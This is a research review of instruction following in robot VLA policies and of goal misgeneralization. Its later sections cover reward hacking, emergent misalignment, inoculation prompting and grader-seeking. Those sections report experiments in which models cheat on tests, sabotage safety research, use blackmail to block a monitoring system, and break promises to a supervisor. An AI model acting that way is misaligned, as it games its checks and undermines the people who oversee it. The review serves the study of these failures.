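Replacing words in an instruction avoids the problem of an empty input and can show which words matter. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced either the nouns or the whole sentence. With random nouns, π0.5 still succeeded 96.6% of the time on the Object set and 81.5% on the Goal set. The Goal score probably stayed high because the remaining words, such as "turn on", still identified some of the ten tasks. With an unrelated sentence, success fell to 64.9% on the Object set and 11.7% on the Goal set.

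In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) degraded the text in smaller steps. Given gibberish or an empty instruction on the Goal set, OpenVLA-OFT usually carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove. It succeeded about a tenth of the time, when that was the right task. On the Object set, it still succeeded 97 to 100% of the time with gibberish.

An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), drew attention to this problem. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO often scored close to zero when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects or changed the task. The robot made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", and it still reached for the bottle's usual place after they removed the bottle.

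But the benchmark's released code had a fault, which Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. In the tests with reworded instructions and changed tasks, the code gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new task, so a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed the changed tasks. Scores from the faulty code on these two tests therefore don't show whether a policy follows instructions. The fault doesn't affect the tests with moved objects. The next table shows Chen and colleagues' corrected results, averaged here over the four sets.

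| Change to the task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | 96% | 92% |
| Object positions swapped | 27% | 1% |
| Task changed | 26% | 20% |

The policies still did badly when given the correct instructions. On the Object set, π0.5 scored 11%, while a simple program that used the instruction and the objects' positions solved 90 of 100 attempts, which shows that the changed tasks were possible.

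The table also shows why success with reworded instructions is a poor test of whether a policy follows them. Rewording doesn't change the required movement, so a policy that ignores the words can still pass. Only a change that requires a different action can show whether the policy uses the instruction.

### Naming another visible object

Jiang and colleagues made such a change by naming a different object in the same scene. The object was visible and within reach, and in simulation the policies had seen it during training. The researchers tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will look. They recorded which object the robot clearly tried to reach or pick up.

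| Policy | Tried to take the named object | Tried to take the old target |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Poor motor control can't explain these failures, since the robots usually completed the old task. In simulation, π0.5 completed the old task in 69.5% of attempts and the task it was given in 11.5%. However, the simulated test used LIBERO's Object set, where the shortcut is easiest to learn, so the numbers don't show how often the same policies would fail in scenes with several familiar tasks.

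### Putting a familiar scene in conflict with a new instruction

Xie and Alanwar compared both kinds of scene by giving the robot the instruction for another task that was possible from the same starting position. They then checked whether the robot completed the instructed task, the scene's usual task or neither. This is more informative than a single success rate because it distinguishes following the scene instead of the instruction from failing at both tasks.

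On the Goal set, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both completed the task in the swapped instruction 97% of the time. On the Object set, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of attempts and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of attempts, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. So the two policies handle a conflict between instruction and scene differently, even though both learned from demonstrations of the same tasks.

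Jiang and colleagues found a much stronger preference for the old object in π0.5 than Xie and Alanwar did. The two studies may have used different versions of the policy or different pairs of objects, so a designer shouldn't assume either result applies to another copy of π0.5.

A policy can learn to follow the instruction even when the scene also predicts the task. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image of the Goal set, with a different colour for each task. A policy trained on these images could have identified every task from the square, but it still followed 92% of swapped instructions, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task that matched the square only 7 to 8% of the time.

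Xie and Alanwar suggest that the network could already use words, so it fitted the demonstrations before it needed the square. The formula from Lian and colleagues therefore shows when a policy can do without the instruction, but whether the policy actually ignores it also depends on which cue is easier to learn.

The conflict test can also keep the instruction fixed and change the image. Lin and colleagues trained a small policy on short movements such as lowering an object. It moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with the matching image and 63% with no image. With an image from the opposite movement, it did so in only 35% of cases, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

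These tests concern instructions about what the robot should do. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates these from advice on how to do it, such as where to grasp an object. Accurate advice should raise the success rate of a policy that uses it, or at least not lower it.

### Instructions that the network encodes but rarely uses

A policy could pick the wrong object because its network doesn't encode the new word, or because it does but the word has too little effect on the action. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal numbers. Their probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly, even though the policy usually picked the old one.

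The probes read the parts of the network that process the instruction. Those parts receive the object's name directly, so it is unsurprising that the probes can recover it. This result shows that the network retains the word, but not that it has linked the word to the right object in the image. In one example, the instruction named the barbecue sauce, but the network's attention from that word stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

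Jiang and colleagues found that changing the object named in the instruction altered the predicted actions, but usually not enough to send the arm to the new object. By their measure, the instruction accounted for about a quarter of the input to π0.5's actions on LIBERO and a tenth on the real robot.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) found that some words in an instruction matter much more than others. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions for recorded moments from LIBERO's longer tasks. They then copied internal values from a run with the correct instruction into a run with the altered one to see which layers changed the predicted action. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly when "left" became "right" or the instruction was empty, but weakly when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. In GR00T,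 naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

This fits a policy that chooses its object mainly from the scene. But the robots never acted on these predictions, and the researchers compared every prediction with the original demonstration. A strong reaction to "right" therefore doesn't mean the robot would have moved right. The details for π0.5 are also less certain, because the fast method's estimates of the effects had almost no correlation with direct measurements in that model.

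Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for some failures. They observed π0.5 in 381 attempts with changed instructions or scenes, and 69% resembled a demonstrated task or a mixture of several. When they changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the policy performed another task from training in 21 of 30 attempts. A policy that ignored language would have kept doing the original task, so the new words did change the behaviour, but only to another familiar movement.

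### Rewarding actions that the image doesn't predict

LangForce tries to make the policy use its instruction without collecting new demonstrations. It starts from Bayes' rule:

π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) = *p*(*a* | *v*) × *p*(ℓ | *a*, *v*) / *p*(ℓ | *v*)

The first factor on the right is how likely the action is given only the image. The other two show how much better the instruction can be guessed once the action is known. LangForce aims to increase

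log ( π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) / *p*(*a* | *v*) )

Suppose a policy that receives both the image and the instruction assigns a probability of 0.8 to pressing the coffee button. If the probability given the image alone is also 0.8, the ratio of the two is 1 and its natural logarithm is zero, so the instruction has not changed how likely the action is. If the probability given the image alone is 0.1, the ratio is 8 and its logarithm is about 2.1, so the instruction has made the action eight times as likely.

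To estimate both probabilities with one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, which pass information to the part that produces movements. Each token can use only the input that comes before it. In the first pass, the 64 tokens come after the image but before the instruction, so they can use only the image. In the second, they come after both. The network learns to predict the demonstrated action in both passes, and an extra loss term trains the tokens from the first pass to help predict the instruction.

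The extra term doesn't directly measure the ratio above, because tokens calculated from the image alone can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. The experiments are better evidence for LangForce than its derivation is.

In a simulator that differed from the training data, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the 64 tokens without the rest of the method gave 57.5%. On the 24 household tasks, LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%. The most relevant test used a real robot trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene, so only the instruction indicated which one to take. The robot succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts with LangForce and 71 without it. Taking the wrong vegetable and dropping the right one both counted as failures, so part of the gain could come from better grasping.

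Other remedies also work with existing demonstrations:

- *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) combines the policy's actions with those of an image-only policy while the robot is running, in a way that strengthens the influence of the words.
- Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, look for weights that still work after small changes, in order to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. They report that this improved instruction following by over 55%.
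- Lin and colleagues first train the policy on short movements with descriptions but no images. Mixing this with ordinary training raised success on real tasks by 45 percentage points over a policy without such pretraining, though this measures overall success and not obedience to changed instructions.

### Training on scenes that permit several tasks

Lian and colleagues themselves describe better data as the more fundamental solution. If the coffee robot sees the cup beside the machine in demonstrations of both making coffee and washing up, it has to use the instruction to copy them all. OpenVLA-OFT's 97% on the Goal set shows that training on such data can work very well.

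However, the benefit may not carry over to other scenes. Xie and Alanwar tested a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four LIBERO sets. It followed 98% of swapped instructions where the training scene had allowed several tasks, but none where the layout had always been enough to identify the task. A few ambiguous scenes in a large dataset may therefore not be enough to make a policy follow instructions in the other scenes.

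Chen and colleagues instead kept the instruction and changed the scene so that it required a different movement. In simulation, they mirrored the scene and the arm's path, replayed the mirrored path and kept it if it succeeded. They also trained the policy on each original and its altered version together. Success rates rose from 36% to 59% with swapped object positions and from 21% to 28% on changed tasks.

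A real robot trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts in new positions. With 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30 of 40. Training on matched pairs raised this to 35.

The policy learned only the distinctions that its training data required. In tests on the Spatial set, when the instruction named a new destination, the policy used the old one in 29 of 30 attempts without the added scenes and in 3 of 30 with them. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object, because every Spatial instruction in training had been about a bowl. To teach the robot to distinguish cups from bowls, a designer needs scenes in which either could be the target.

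In *HarnessPAI* (2026), extra demonstrations of LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks raised π0.5's success on them from 34.9% to 73.7%. The test used the same 60 tasks with new starting states, so it shows that the policy can learn these combinations of scene and instruction, but not that it would follow the instruction in a new combination.

### Whether reinforcement learning strengthens instruction following

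Reinforcement learning could weaken the shortcut if ignoring the instruction lowers reward. If ten tasks are equally likely in one scene and the robot can complete only one per attempt, a policy that ignores its instruction succeeds at most 10% of the time. But if each scene always has the same task, such a policy can earn every reward, so training would not penalize it for ignoring the instruction.

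The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which effect is more common in practice. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) fine-tunes policies with reinforcement learning and tests them under seven kinds of change, including new instructions, camera angles and lighting. It reports average success over the whole test set, so a higher score could come entirely from handling new camera angles better. Prompt Driven Exploration's success with new wordings of the microwave task doesn't settle the question either, because all the wordings described the same action.

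In more relevant work, Chen and colleagues found that policies trained on altered scenes kept much of their advantage over other policies after standard reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone didn't teach the other policies what the altered scenes had taught. But the result is mostly about adapting to new positions, not choosing between instructions.

The reward may be part of the problem. *CounterAlign* (2026) argues that learned success detectors measure whether a task is complete but not whether the actions match the instruction. It trains a separate reward to measure that match and uses it with recorded data to improve the policy.

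Reinforcement learning may also increase the influence of images, though the evidence is indirect. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made vision-language agents pay more attention to the image and answer questions about it better. In a robot, greater attention to the image could help the policy find the object that the instruction names, or it could make the policy more likely to follow the scene and ignore the instruction.

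A designer can check whether reinforcement learning has strengthened instruction following by running Xie and Alanwar's test before and after training, with the same scenes and swapped instructions. It has if the robot completes more of the instructed tasks and fewer of the old ones. If success rises only when the instruction matches the familiar scene, the robot may just have become better at the task it would have done anyway.

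## Checking which goal is learned when words and reward can come apart

A robot policy can ignore its instruction and still earn every reward if the scene alone always shows which task to do. A similar problem can arise when there is no instruction and the reward is correct. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the goal the designer meant.

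### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. They trained agents with PPO on many levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

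The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck on an unfamiliar obstacle has a different problem, because its skills have failed.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

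*p*_agent averages over rewards *R* that an agent might be pursuing, and *p*_device averages over policies *d* that nobody has optimised for anything. In both, η is how plausible each reward or policy was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation but *p*_agent is on average higher than *p*_device.

This definition doesn't identify a single goal, because many rewards can explain the same path. For example, an agent that runs to the right also reaches the wall there. Further tests suggested that the part of the network that chooses actions had learned "move right" rather than "move to the wall". The part that predicts returns had learned a different stand-in for the coin, based on location. The experiment measured where the agents went, and "the agent wants to go right" is shorthand for that behaviour.

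Agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test when it had been placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% × 10 = 0.2 points per training level on average, so even a small penalty can be enough to change which goal an agent learns.

In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, which requires keys. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, they routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. An agent can therefore keep pursuing a subgoal when it no longer helps, even if the designer never rewarded that subgoal.

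### Whether a written goal would settle the matter

If the designer adds the sentence "get the coin" to the agent's input in every CoinRun level, an agent that ignores the sentence earns as much reward as one that follows it, because the coin is always at the end. Adding a second instruction, "go to the wall", doesn't change this while the coin is next to the wall.

The instruction affects the reward only when the coin and the wall are in different places and the text determines which one earns the reward. If that happens in 10% of episodes and the two instructions are equally common, an agent that always runs to the wall fails in 5% of all episodes, so training can favour an agent that reads the instruction.

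Langosco and colleagues didn't give their agents any text, so their experiments don't test this argument. The robot experiments support it, since OpenVLA-OFT followed swapped instructions only in scenes where its training had included several tasks. A pretrained model may already connect "coin" with coins, so the text can influence its behaviour from the start. But if running right always earns full reward, the reward does nothing to preserve that influence.

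### Letting a language model correct the goal

Text can also influence training through the reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using a maze game from the CoinRun study in which a mouse looks for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, and agents tended to learn to go there.

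The researchers trained an agent for 50 million steps and showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of its attempts. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers followed its suggestion to move the cheese, ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and collected 158 attempts. GPT-4 then compared 1,800 pairs of attempts. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because it tended to choose whichever attempt came second.

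The researchers trained a reward network on these comparisons, then trained the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes with this network as its reward. They repeated the experiment with ten sizes of the region where the cheese could be. For seven sizes, the corrected agent earned more in the test mazes than an agent trained only on the original reward. For the other three, the two agents earned about the same. Both agents still earned the maximum reward in training.

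When the cheese was always in the same place, the correction made no difference. The new reward could penalise going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the cheese was never elsewhere in those training mazes. The biggest gain came with a region of size 4, where the training mazes sometimes separated the two goals.

The study doesn't compare this method with continuing to train the agent in the varied mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory designed the method for cases where the designer can't change the training environment or has no reward for the new one. In their experiment, however, they could create the new mazes and run the agent in them, and a program can easily check whether a mouse has reached the cheese. The language model may have been most useful for identifying the need to move the cheese.

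### Permission to cheat

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the reward can be wrong when language models learn to program. Usually, a program runs tests on the model's code and gives a reward if they pass. The model can also earn the reward by ending that program before the tests run, or by writing the expected answers into its code. Rewards earned in these ways are false positives, and earning them on purpose is called *reward hacking*.

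Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent this. The designer adds text to the training prompt that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then removes that text after training.

Designers who use Prompt Driven Exploration or hints want a skill learned under one prompt to carry over to another, while those who use inoculation prompting hope that cheating learned under one prompt won't carry over.

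Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model to imitate programs that all passed a visible test by cheating. Some training prompts included an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When tested without this instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same programs with normal prompts. With two of the four instructions tried, it also solved more problems than it had before training.

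The instructions' meaning was important, as four unrelated ones, such as one forbidding code in C#, worked much worse. In a test on flattery, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it much less effective. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, so choosing an instruction by how much bad behaviour it brought out failed.

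In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested how a prompt's meaning affects what a model learns. They trained GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented it, and so did a description of a model whose code often has subtle errors. A similar description that didn't mention errors didn't prevent it.

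Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. When a model learns to imitate text, the update to a word's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If the prompt raises *p* from 1% to 90%, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.10, and the update shrinks in proportion.

Another explanation, the original one, is that a model that cheats with permission is still doing as it was told, so it doesn't learn to disobey. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project doubted this and suggested that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so the examples no longer push it towards cheating. The experiments measured how models behaved after training and don't settle which explanation is right.

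### Anthropic's study and a replication

These two papers used supervised training, in which a model imitates finished answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reinforcement learning, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks that left room for cheating, taken from Anthropic's real training process. The models learned about possible cheats either from the prompt or from artificial documents they had trained on earlier.

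Jose and Stastny (2026) write in *Shallow Beliefs* that models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. This was the most reliable remedy Anthropic tested.

Jose and Stastny built an open version of the experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. All prompts described the cheats, and some added a sentence such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it, and in another, it could frame a colleague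 for breaking the law.

They combined the results into a misalignment score, where higher is worse. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs. Those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. A few words in the prompt therefore changed how far the bad behaviour spread, but did not stop the cheating.

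Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55, which was worse than without the documents.

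Documents did influence later training in a separate test, where they described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents reasoned this way much more often once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one, such as a link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and companies may train on far more documents. Still, the experiment shows that a model can endorse a statement without that statement controlling what it learns from reward.

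Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have produced less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Misalignment was highest on average with the prompt that asked for cheating. But one of the researchers agreed in a comment that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. In other training runs on varied coding tasks, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to reward hack frequently but showed almost no wider misbehaviour, so the spread that inoculation is supposed to prevent doesn't always happen.

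### When the bad behaviour is only hidden

The strongest objection to inoculation prompting is that the bad behaviour may remain in the model and reappear under a similar prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that can make it answer as if it were Hitler. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a prompt, seven of them gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time.

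When the researchers put the training prompt back, the rate of the behaviour was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. It was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different training prompt, the behaviour returned only when the test prompt used very similar wording. A designer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could therefore miss the problem, so the tests should also include prompts that resemble or contradict the training prompt.

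Reinforcement learning may reduce this risk because the model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written to trivia questions. With the training prompt restored, 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. With prompts that were similar or opposite to the training prompt, the rate was zero. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, and all three models still learned by imitation. Mallen also notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission to cheat worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while imitation needed prompts that described the specific cheat.

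Some of the benefit may also come from the model tying what it learns to the training prompt, and have little to do with permission. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed training prompt can have this effect, even on behaviour the designer wants to keep. Varying the wording helped the good behaviour carry over to normal prompts, but also brought back some of the bad behaviour.

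This can't be the whole explanation, because meaningless prompts did worse in several experiments. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and prompts that asked for the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain bad behaviour and training on clean examples with ordinary prompts.

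Suppressing a bad habit also doesn't teach a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on users' false mathematical claims. Inoculated models rarely both rejected the claim and gave the right answer.

### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

Even a model that never cheats could have learned the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did. If the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, always rewards what users want, then seeking a high score and helping the user lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these two goals by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

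Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of artificial documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers a certain coding style and users who prefer the alternative. For the other, the preferences were reversed. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model might have assumed that users shared it and adopted the style to help them.

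If *R* is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

Δ = logit *R*(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit *R*(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

where logit *R* = log( *R* / (1 − *R*) ). A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers also tested OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in place of the users, and compared these other authorities with each other.

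To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. By the same method, a version trained to cheat on coding tests was much more sensitive to the grader than the original model was. On one coding-style test, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

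The main experiment tested models from four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. Differences that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

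A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
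|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the documents about honesty, the documents about finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern.

However, the late model broke its promise nearly as often before it trained on any documents. The large gap arose mostly because the documents in which the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise. The experiment therefore shows that the model's honesty came to depend on what the grader rewarded in the documents, but not that the other documents made it less honest.

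### What else could explain the change

A later model might remember the documents better, or reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. The comparisons without the grader don't fully rule this out, because better memory would magnify even a slight preference for the grader but would leave the measured difference between users and leaders at zero if the model gives them equal weight. Højmark and colleagues examined both possibilities and several others, and report that none adequately explains the results.

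The documents could also have side effects. Jose and Stastny's documents made their model more willing to use blackmail before it had any reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues avoided describing how AI models behave, so that their model couldn't just imitate the documents, but they didn't broadly compare the models before and after training on the documents. Differences in how believable the documents were can't explain the trend if those differences affected every stage equally, but a later model might judge the documents differently.

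The trend may also depend on the measure. In separate tests of reward-seeking without these documents, rates of acting to please a grader were similar at the two stages the researchers compared, between 39% and 42%.

Even if the measurement is right, it doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might treat approval as a goal in itself or seek it to protect some other goal, and the researchers' definition deliberately covers both. The model might also have learned a habit that applies only to tasks resembling its training. The experiment covered one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and used versions of o3 without the safety training that a released model receives.
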